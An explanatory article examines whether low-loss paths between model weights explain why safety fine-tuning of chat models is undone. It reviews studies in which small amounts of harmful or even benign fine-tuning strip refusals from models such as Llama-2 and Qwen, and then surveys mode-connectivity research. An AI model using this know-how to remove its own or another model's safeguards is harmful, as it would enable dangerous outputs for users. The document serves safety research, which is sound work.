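# Do low-loss paths between safe and harmful model weights explain how safety fine-tuning is undone?

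## What does it mean to say that safety fine-tuning is shallow?

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. It happens after the model has learned most of what it knows, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Researchers often explain this by calling the tuning "shallow", a word that covers several different claims. One of these claims comes from the geometry of neural networks. In 2018 two groups found continuous paths between the weights of separately trained networks along which the error stays low. If such a path also connects a safe language model to a harmful one, moving the weights a short distance along it might be enough to remove the refusals.

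### Weights, loss and solutions

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Llama-2-7b-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion of them. Since the weights determine how the model behaves, we can represent the model by their values, which define a point in a space with about seven billion dimensions, called weight space. Every model of the same design is a point in this space, including the helpful ones, the dangerous ones, and the far more numerous ones that output noise.

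Training moves the point, and to do so it needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the usual loss comes from guessing the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Averaged over $N$ words, with $\theta$ for the weights,

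$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Each training step works out which small change to the weights would lower $L$ fastest and moves them roughly that way.

A loss landscape treats the loss $L$ as the height of the ground above each point in weight space. Training moves the weights downhill until the loss stops falling much, and the weights where it ends are called a solution, or minimum. (Hills and valleys in two dimensions are a poor guide to a space with seven billion dimensions, where there are far more ways around an obstacle.) The landscape depends on the dataset as well as the network. A model that refuses harmful requests has low loss on a dataset of refusals, but high loss on a dataset of compliant answers to the same requests.

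Chat models go through at least two such descents. The first, pre-training, uses an enormous amount of text and produces a model that can continue almost any document, including a dangerous one. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, including refusals, and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, is a typical recent case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training text and later trained the model to refuse unsafe requests.

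Anyone who fine-tunes the finished model starts from its weights $\theta$ and looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes a new set of answers $a_i$ to prompts $u_i$ more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta).$$

No term in this expression protects the earlier safety training. Whether the refusals survive depends on where the descent happens to go.

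### How little training it takes

A model's refusals often do not survive further fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this problem widely known with *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers, then gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each response for harm from 1 to 5. Ten training examples raised the share of responses with the worst score from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8% and 80.0% respectively. The ten-example run on Llama-2 updated the weights only five times and used far less data than safety tuning, which takes thousands or millions of data points.

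Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a commonly used set of everyday instructions, the same measure rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. So training that pushes directly against refusal cannot be the whole explanation.

Qi and colleagues concluded that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". That may be right, but the small number of examples needed to undo the training doesn't establish it. Large pre-trained models learn most new behaviours from few examples, and without a control experiment we can't tell whether another capability would have been just as easy to remove as refusal.

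In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the loss of refusal with the loss of another trained skill. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. They also trained both models on science questions and then fine-tuned them on the same 100 examples. Accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. Refusal looks unusually fragile by comparison, although Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%.

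When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, a method that confines the weight change to a limited set of directions, the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4% and 4.5%, below where it had started. With 5,000 examples, it reached 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Similar data can evidently produce quite different models depending on how training is allowed to change the weights. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate down to zero.

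The evidence so far suggests that later or larger models hold up no better than these mid-sized ones from 2024. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including the newer Qwen3 family, some models without chat tuning and five with added defences. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and counted only altered models that had lost at most a tenth of their score on a hard knowledge test. All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. In preliminary runs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version had reached 0.83 under the same kind of attack. These are the worst cases from dozens of attempts per model and attack, so they show what a persistent attacker can achieve but are a poor guide to a typical run. Harmless fine-tuning again raised scores by less, giving an average of 0.35 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with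 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the undoing of safety fine-tuning as an established risk of open-weight release.

### Three claims under one word

According to the geometric hypothesis, the weights of a safety-tuned model and those of a harmful counterpart lie in one connected region of low loss, so a small change of weights leads from one to the other. The harmful counterpart is a model that complies with harmful requests but is otherwise about as competent.

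A low-loss path between the safe and harmful models requires a loss that is low at both ends, such as the loss on ordinary text or harmless tasks. Loss on a set of refusals would not work, because the harmful model has a high loss there by construction. The harmful model must also stay competent. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and maximised only harmful compliance, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%, which put the model outside the low-loss region.

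A low-loss path can connect safe and harmful weights that are far apart. Calling safety fine-tuning shallow tends to hide this, because the word is used for several different claims. In a single paragraph, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) offers as evidence of shallowness that ten examples can undo the tuning, that it depends on a small fraction of neurons, and that a single direction in the model's internal activity can control refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses the term only for tuning that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The question of paths requires separating three claims: that harmful weights are close to the safe ones, that the tuning left the underlying capabilities in place, and that no loss barrier lies between the safe and harmful weights.

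The most literal meaning of "shallow" is that the weights are close together. Distance in weight space is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a fine-tuning run that moved a model's weights by 6.34, less than half a percent of the weight vector's length of 1,427.2. That model makes decisions and does not chat, so the figure is only an illustration. Counts of examples or updates are a rough proxy for distance. Five updates of ordinary size can't move the weights far, but training on a hundred examples may involve small updates or large ones. Distance also doesn't translate directly into behaviour, since a tiny move in a sensitive direction can matter more than a long one in a direction where the outputs hardly change.

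The claim about capabilities is that safety training left them in place, and it does not depend on geometry. Its best-known form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that alignment mainly changes the style of a model's output and leaves its core capabilities as they were. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces this hypothesis to an earlier paper called LIMA. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss fits it well. Wallace and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and refusals of unsafe prompts fell to near 0% while scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held up. Rewarding compliance would not obviously teach a model science, so the model presumably already had the ability when it was refusing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes more cautiously that the studies so far are compatible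 with the general hypothesis in selected models but do not establish that training after pre-training changes only style.

A model that never had the capability behaves very differently. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such material, some 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards added after pre-training typically give way within several hundred steps, often far fewer. (The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone placed it in the prompt.)

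Their models also suggest why closeness does not imply intact capabilities. If a developer gave one of them light refusal training, a few updates would probably remove the refusals, moving the weights only a short distance and without meeting a barrier. The model would then answer questions about pathogens, but incorrectly. Intact capabilities do not imply closeness either. If refusal were built into a network in many redundant copies, any one of which could block an answer, the dangerous knowledge would be untouched, yet the nearest weights that comply could be far away because every copy would have to be removed.

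That leaves the barrier. The simplest test is interpolation, which mixes two models weight by weight. With $\theta_S$ for the safe model and $\theta_H$ for the harmful one, the mixtures are

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_S + \alpha\,\theta_H, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and the barrier on this straight line is the largest amount by which the loss at $\theta_\alpha$ exceeds the level expected from the two ends, $(1-\alpha)L(\theta_S)+\alpha L(\theta_H)$. If both ends have a loss of 1.0 and the midpoint has a loss of 3.0, there is a barrier of at least 2.0. A barrier on the straight line does not rule out a low route that bends around it.

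Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point can still have a loss barrier between them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of a small output layer. The classifiers fell into two clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between two models in the same cluster, but rose in the middle of the line between models from different clusters. Both clusters had much the same competence at the task, but one treated sentences more or less as unordered bags of words, while the other used syntax. The paper also reports that plain distance sorts the models in a similar way, so models on opposite sides of the barrier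 tend to be farther apart. In 2018, the two groups found the converse, low-loss paths between distant networks trained from separate random starts.

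## What did the 2018 experiments on low-loss paths find?

In 2018, two groups working independently found low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Before then, researchers usually pictured each trained network as a point at the bottom of its own valley, surrounded by high loss. There seemed to be good evidence for this, because averaging the weights of two networks with the same design but different random starts often produces a network that does no better than guessing.

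Most of the networks in the 2018 experiments were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100.

### One trainable bend

The method of Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, is close to ordinary training. They took two finished networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, trained in the same way from different random starts, and held both fixed. Then they added a third set of weights, $\beta$, to bend the route between them. In the simplest version the route runs straight from $\theta_1$ to $\beta$ and then straight on to $\theta_2$. With $t$ running from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, this one-bend chain is

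$$\phi_\beta(t)=\begin{cases}2\left(t\,\beta+(\tfrac12-t)\,\theta_1\right), & 0\le t\le \tfrac12\\[2pt] 2\left((t-\tfrac12)\,\theta_2+(1-t)\,\beta\right), & \tfrac12\le t\le 1.\end{cases}$$

They also used a smooth alternative, the quadratic Bezier curve, which bends towards $\beta$ without passing through it:

$$\phi_\beta(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\beta+t^2\,\theta_2.$$

The aim is to choose $\beta$ so that the expected loss of the network at a random point on the route is as low as possible:

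$$\ell(\beta)=\int_0^1 L(\phi_\beta(t))\,dt=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\,L(\phi_\beta(t)).$$

The bend, $\beta$, starts at the midpoint of the straight line. At each step the algorithm draws a random $t$, mixes the three sets of weights to get the network at that point, and computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of training data. It then moves $\beta$ downhill, leaving the two trained networks fixed. The gradient is scaled by the share of $\beta$ in the mixture, which is $2t(1-t)$ for the Bezier curve, so $\beta$ moves much more when the point is near the middle of the curve than when it is near either end. One pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

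Because $\ell$ averages over $t$ rather than over distance along the curve, it gives too little weight to stretches that the curve crosses quickly. Garipov and colleagues also computed the average over distance, and the two averages were nearly equal in all their experiments.

The table gives the highest test error (in %) at the ends and along each route. The last column gives the lengths of the curve and the chain as multiples of the straight line's length.

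| Network and data | Ends | Straight line | Bezier curve | One-bend chain | Length (curve, chain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.50 | 3.18 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.38, 1.73 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.01 | 90.00 | 7.01 | 7.28 | 1.55, 1.83 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.74 | 80.00 | 6.24 | 7.35 | 2.13, 3.48 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.56 | 66.60 | 4.83 | 10.38 | 1.83, 1.95 |
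| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.94 | 99.01 | 31.23 | 30.92 | 1.52, 1.64 |

For VGG-16, a standard image network, the worst point on the straight line between the two endpoints did no better than guessing, while the worst point on the Bezier curve was as accurate as the less accurate endpoint. The chain between the two Wide ResNets was an exception. Its test error reached 10.38%, more than double the error at the endpoints, even though its training loss never rose above 0.037 and every sampled point classified all the training images correctly. A path found by minimizing one loss can therefore stay low on that loss while a closely related measure rises.

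One of the experiments involved language. Garipov and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind chat models, to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 79 means roughly that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 79 equally likely words. The two ends had test perplexities of 78.7 and 78.9. The worst point on the straight line had 615.7, and the worst point on the Bezier curve had 84.0. Converted back to loss, that is a barrier of about 2.06 on the line and 0.06 on the curve. (Large language models are a separate case, which needs its own evidence.)

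### Different routes, different networks

The low-loss paths were all longer than the straight line, in one case three and a half times as long. $\ell(\beta)$ doesn't penalize length, so shorter low-loss paths may exist. Larger networks seem to have shorter, flatter paths. When Garipov and colleagues widened the layers of a small convolutional network, the highest loss on the curve came closer to the loss at its ends, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line.

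The paths are also not unique. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, using different random seeds. The networks were 50 apart in weight space, and the bends in the two chains ended up 29.6 apart, although both had started from the same midpoint.

A low-loss path between two networks would mean little if every network on it were just a rescaled copy of one of the two. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, you can shrink the weights towards zero so that all the output scores shrink by the same factor. The highest score stays highest, so the predicted label doesn't change. Any two such networks are therefore connected by a path through zero that keeps the accuracy of the ends everywhere except at zero itself. Garipov and colleagues describe this construction as trivial, and it doesn't keep the loss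 low. As the scores shrink, the probabilities even out, and on CIFAR-10 the loss rises towards 2.3, the value for a uniform guess.

To check that their own curves were different, they averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network further along the curve. Averaging helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the error of the pair began to fall at about $t=0.1$, and from $t=0.4$ it was as low as when the two ends were averaged. The networks on the curve therefore behave differently, even though their losses are almost the same. This is the paper's most suggestive result for safety, since what a network does on particular inputs can evidently change while its loss stays flat.

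Low-loss paths can connect networks trained with different settings. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) applied the same algorithm to a reference VGG-16 and six variants, each with one change to its training. One variant used batches of 4,000 images instead of 100. Others had a different optimiser, a hundredth of the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a wider spread of starting weights, or no data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). The algorithm found a high-accuracy curve from the reference to each variant within a few passes through the data. However, all seven networks learned the same task from the same labelled photographs.

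### A chain of points and its detours

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, started from a slightly different question. They wanted the path with the lowest peak:

$$p^*=\arg\min_{p\,:\,\theta_1\to\theta_2}\ \max_{\theta\in p} L(\theta).$$

Draxler and colleagues searched for low-loss paths using the nudged elastic band, a method chemists use to find how a molecule gets from one stable arrangement to another. The method places a row of intermediate networks, called pivots, along the straight line between two trained networks and joins neighbours with imaginary springs. Each pivot then moves under two forces, one from the slope of the loss and one from the springs.

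Left alone, these forces spoil the search. With weak springs the pivots slide down towards the two ends, and the high part of the path, the part of interest, is left with few pivots. With stiff springs the path pulls itself straight and cuts across high ground. The nudged version keeps only the part of the loss force that is perpendicular to the path and only the part of the spring force that runs along it. The pivots can then move sideways off a ridge but can't slide away from it lengthwise. (Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that worked everywhere, so in practice they dropped the springs and spaced the pivots out again at every step.)

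An automated version, AutoNEB, starts with few pivots and checks the loss at nine places between each pair of neighbouring pivots. Where the loss is well above the level expected from the two pivots, it inserts another. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 such rounds for each path, which takes about as much computation as training the network once.

The result can still be a poor path, because the band can settle in a local optimum. Their remedy uses other trained networks as stepping stones. If the best known path from A to B peaks at $L_{AB}$ and the one from B to C peaks at $L_{BC}$, then joining them gives a path from A to C, and the lowest possible peak between A and C satisfies

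$$L^*_{AC}\le \max\{L_{AB},\,L_{BC}\}.$$

They trained ten networks of each design, giving 45 pairs per design. Nine paths from one network to each of the others put an upper limit on the barrier for every pair, because any two networks can be connected through the first. The algorithm then removes the path with the highest barrier, which splits the networks into two groups, and looks for a lower path between a different pair across the split. It repeats this until it has tried every pair or the computing budget runs out. A detour through a third network may lower the peak loss, but it can also make the path much longer. Even the individual paths were at least 1.5 times as long as the straight line between their endpoints.

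The table shows the average training loss at the solutions and at the highest points of the paths. ResNets and DenseNets are deep networks with connections that skip layers. The first number in each name is the number of layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10, solutions | CIFAR-10, highest point | CIFAR-100, solutions | CIFAR-100, highest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 convolutional layer, 12 channels | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 1.6167 | 1.9029 |
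| 1 convolutional layer, 96 channels | 0.3324 | 0.3900 | 1.0549 | 1.3304 |
| 3 convolutional layers, 48 channels | 0.0918 | 0.1164 | 0.4393 | 0.6124 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 0.3528 | 0.5442 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.0031 | 0.0060 | 0.0753 | 0.2117 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 0.0101 | 0.0808 |
| DenseNet-100-12-BC | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 0.0223 |

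For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, the loss rises from 0.0008 at the ends of the path to 0.0046 at its highest point. That is nearly a sixfold increase, but both values are tiny compared with an untrained network's loss of 2.3. Test error rises from 5.6% to 6.0%. Ordinary training took 205 of its 266 passes through the data to bring the loss down to 0.0046.

Barriers were higher on CIFAR-100. For DenseNet-40-12, loss rises along the path from 0.0101 to 0.0808, and test error rises from 26.3% to 27.7%. The phrase "essentially no barriers" fits ResNet-56 less well, because its loss peaks at 0.2978, seven times the loss at its solutions. In ordinary training, the loss falls to that peak level about halfway through.

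Draxler and colleagues conclude that barriers shrink as networks get wider and especially as they get deeper. The broad trend is clear in the table but not strict, since ResNet-56 has higher peaks than the shallower ResNet-44 on both datasets. AutoNEB gives only an upper limit on barrier height, so it may have missed lower-loss paths for ResNet-56.

### How one spare neuron opens a path

Draxler and colleagues suggest that these paths exist because large networks have more capacity than they need, so one part can change while the rest keeps the answers right. They illustrate this with XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden neurons, which they call Alice and Bob, can compute it.

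Suppose each neuron adds its two inputs and a constant, called its bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron Alice has bias 0 and neuron Bob has bias −1. The network multiplies Alice's output by 1 and Bob's by −2, then adds the results. For inputs (0,0), both neurons output 0, so the network outputs 0. For (0,1) or (1,0), Alice outputs 1 and Bob outputs 0, so the network outputs 1. For (1,1), Alice outputs 2 and Bob outputs 1, so the network outputs 2 − 2 = 0.

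Swapping the two neurons' parameters moves the network to a different point in weight space but doesn't change the function it computes. Halfway along the straight line between the two points, both neurons have bias −0.5 and output weight −0.5, and the network outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 instead of the correct 0, 1, 1 and 0.

No curved path keeps the loss low either. Alice's output weight must go from 1 to −2, so it must be zero at some point along the path. At that point only Bob contributes, and a single neuron of this kind can't compute XOR. Its output can only rise or only fall as its weighted input grows, whereas XOR has to rise and then fall.

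Adding a third neuron, Charlie, removes the obstacle. Charlie starts with an output weight of 0, so it has no effect at first. The table shows one route, listing each neuron's bias and then its output weight.

| Move | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | −1, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Change Charlie's bias to −1 | 0, 1 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Shift Bob's output weight to Charlie | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, −2 |
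| Change Bob's bias to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −2 |
| Shift Alice's output weight to Bob | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Change Alice's bias to −1 | −1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Shift Charlie's output weight to Alice | −1, −2 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Change Charlie's bias back to 0 | −1, −2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The answers stay correct and the loss stays zero along the whole route, including between the rows of the table. A bias changes only while that neuron's output weight is zero, so the change doesn't affect the answers. Output weight shifts only between two neurons with the same bias. These have identical outputs, so only the sum of their weights matters, and the shift leaves that sum unchanged. The route is about two and a half times as long as the straight line.

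Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a general version. Their result starts from a network that has just enough neurons to reach zero loss and can do so in only one way, apart from reordering its neurons. With $r$ neurons in one hidden layer, each of the $r!$ orderings is an isolated point. Adding one neuron to each layer joins these points into a single connected set with zero loss. For a network that needs two hidden neurons and has three, they count 12 flat pieces in this set, which meet one another.

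That proof covers reordered copies of one solution, while the 2018 networks had learned different functions. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, dealt with the harder case. They call a solution $\varepsilon$-dropout stable if, roughly, half the neurons in each layer can fall silent, with the rest rescaled to compensate, and the loss goes up by no more than $\varepsilon$. Between any two such solutions they proved that there is a path with

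$$L(\phi(t))\le \max\{L(\theta_1),L(\theta_2)\}+\varepsilon.$$

The construction first turns off half of the neurons in each network. It then builds the working half of the second network inside the idle half of the first, where it has no effect on the output. Next, it shifts the final layer's weights from one half to the other. The usual losses are convex in those weights, so no mixture has a higher loss than the worse of the two halves. Finally, it puts the neurons in the right order using the same kind of exchange as with Charlie.

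This explains well how a path can join two networks that work quite differently, since one half of the network can do the job while the other half changes. But spare capacity alone doesn't guarantee a path. Kuditipudi and colleagues also proved that for any width of a two-layer ReLU network, there is a dataset that two hidden neurons could fit, but on which some perfect solutions have no low-loss path between them. The explanation therefore depends on training's tendency to find solutions that still work without many of their neurons. According to a summary in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), Nguyen proved that all the weights below any given training loss are connected if one layer has more neurons than there are training samples. That would rule out the exceptions, but few practical networks are that wide.

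### From paths to volumes

If two low-loss chains between the same ends can have quite different bends, loss may also be low in the space between the chains. Benton, Maddox and colleagues tested this in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) by replacing the single bend with several. With one bend, the chain is two line segments, one from each end. With two bends, each end forms a triangle with them, and with three, a tetrahedron. A simplex is the general name for this kind of shape in any number of dimensions.

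They trained the bends one at a time, drawing five random networks from inside the shape at each step and minimising

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{h=1}^{5} L(\phi_h)-\lambda\log V,$$

where $V$ is the volume of the whole shape and $\lambda$ sets how much volume counts. Without the second term the bends could bunch together and the shape could collapse.

Benton and colleagues could add up to ten bends between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the resulting shapes still had substantial volume. An eleventh bend reduced the volume from a maximum of around $10^5$ to about $10^{-4}$, so it added no new direction. They sampled 25 networks from each shape, and all of them classified more than 98% of the training images correctly. They conclude that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. This lower limit depends on one search method, and ten is very few in a space with millions of dimensions.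 The team also joined seven separately trained networks through nine shared bends.

The same method works from a single trained network. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, each new corner took ten more passes through the data, compared with 200 to train the original network. The weights can therefore move some way from a solution in more than one direction while the loss stays low.

### One connected region?

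Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all the weights with a loss below some low threshold form one connected region. Their experiments support this but can't establish it. A low-loss path shows that the barrier between its two ends is no higher than the highest loss measured on the path, provided that the loss doesn't jump between the measured points, but it doesn't show whether untested pairs are connected. They tested only ten networks per design, all from ordinary training, which may reach only some of the possible solutions. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a counterexample, so the conjecture can't hold for every network and dataset.

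Whether solutions lie in a single low-loss region also depends on what loss counts as low. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) defines the region by a loss threshold. For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.005 would include a typical path, while a threshold of 0.001 would include the typical solution but not all of the path. In 2026, the existence of a single region was still unproved even in very simple settings. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) states it as a conjecture for a model that adds numbers modulo 97, with a threshold of 0.0015, after ten repeated searches gave consistent results.

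In the 2018 experiments, both networks in every pair had also been trained on the same objective, either giving the same labels to the same images or predicting the same text. The results can therefore apply to a safe and a harmful model only for a loss that both models share, such as the loss on ordinary text.

Training may not follow a low-loss path even if one exists. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, used AutoNEB to find low-loss paths between Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how steeply the loss rises on either side of them. The loss stayed flat or fell slightly along each path, but it rose much more steeply on either side of the middle than near the ends.

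Steep sides matter because training is noisy. Each step uses only a small batch of data, so the weights jitter around the floor of the valley, and the same jitter costs more where the walls are steep. In a simple model, let $y$ be the position along the valley, $x$ the distance from its floor, and $\tfrac12 g(y)x^2$ the loss. With noise of strength $T$, the average motion along the valley is the same as if the floor had the height

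$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)=T\ln g(y).$$

A level floor thus acts like a hill wherever the walls close in.

Di Carlo and colleagues tested this by starting networks part of the way along a path and training them, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even over a stretch where the loss rose in that direction. Smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which add noise, made them return faster. Without the correction, the networks left the path.

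These networks were still training on the objective they had already learned, so little besides noise moved their weights. Harmful fine-tuning introduces a new objective, whose gradient could easily outweigh this kind of drift.

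## What does a straight path, or a barrier on it, say about two models?

The 2018 curves all had a bend that an algorithm could move until the loss was low. A straight line between two models can't be adjusted, so low loss along it is a much stronger result. Researchers have also used straight lines to judge whether two models solve a task the same way. If that works for chat models, researchers might be able to tell from the weights alone whether fine-tuning has replaced a mechanism or left it in place.

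### Barrier height

Let $\theta_\alpha$ again be a mixture of two models. The barrier height on the straight line between them is $B=\max_\alpha\big[L(\theta_\alpha)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_1)-\alpha L(\theta_2)\big]$. The models are linearly connected for the loss $L$ if $B$ is close to zero.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced an influential version of this measure in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They used the error rate instead of the loss, tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures, and treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. They measured the rise from the plain average of the two ends, which can give a different result from the formula above only if the ends differ. If the loss climbs steadily from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the formula above gives a barrier of 0, while the plain average gives 0.5. Loss on a set of refusals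 could easily climb like this between a safe model and a harmful one.

### Networks with a shared past

According to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), the two known ways to get linearly connected networks are to train both from a common ancestor and to reorder the neurons of one to match the other.

Frankle and colleagues studied how a common ancestor affects the path between two models. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training both on the same data. The two runs differed only in the order of the images and the random alterations applied to them. With $k=0$, the copies started from identical weights, yet the error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits. This barrier disappeared when the networks were copied later: after 1.5% of training for VGG-16,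 3% for ResNet-20, and, on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. After that point, the remaining randomness no longer affected which linearly connected region the network ended up in.

Copies made later also have less training time in which to drift apart, which could have produced the same result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 copies for the full length no matter how late they were made, and the barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

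Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights are an extreme case of shared history. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took an image network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and sketches. They generally found no barrier between two runs that started from the same pre-trained weights, and some mixtures of the two runs' weights performed slightly better than either run. They did find a barrier between two runs trained from random weights, even when both runs started from the same random weights.

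The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space. For the photographs, two of them were 193 apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from random weights. But distance can't fully explain the barriers, because for the chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, and still only the networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier.

The 2018 curves connected networks that had started independently, whereas a harmful-tuned model usually starts from the safety-tuned one and shares all of its pre-training and safety tuning. The results on networks with shared history are the closer precedent. They suggest that loss on ordinary text may stay low along the straight line between the two models, without a search for a curve. If so, we would learn little about safety tuning in particular from finding low loss along that line, since many kinds of fine-tuning would produce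 the same result.

These experiments are an imperfect precedent for harmful fine-tuning, which reverses part of the earlier training, because both copies in them learned the same task. The two clusters of BERT classifiers with a barrier between them are an exception. Juneja and colleagues conclude from them that fine-tuning a pre-trained model may tend to lead to one of a small set of low-loss regions, rather than always to the same one.

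### Networks with their neurons in a different order

Some barriers come only from the order in which a network stores its neurons, as with Alice and Bob in the XOR example. In general, if $P$ is a matrix that re-orders the neurons of layer $\ell$, the new weights $W$ and biases $b$ are

$$W'_\ell=PW_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell=Pb_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1}=W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}.$$

A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about $10^{3498}$ orderings of its neurons that give the same output. Two independently trained networks could therefore learn the same neurons in different orders. Averaging their weights could then produce nonsense, because the average mixes neurons that have different functions.

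In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this accounts for essentially all the barriers between wide networks. Roughly, for almost any two solutions that ordinary training finds, some re-ordering of one would make them linearly connected. *Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), offers a fast way to look for it. Their simplest method seeks the re-ordering $\pi$ that brings the two sets of weights closest together:

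$$\min_\pi\ \|\theta_1-\pi(\theta_2)\|^2.$$

An exact answer is infeasible to compute for deep networks, so the algorithm finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing improves. It usually takes seconds to a few minutes and uses no training data.

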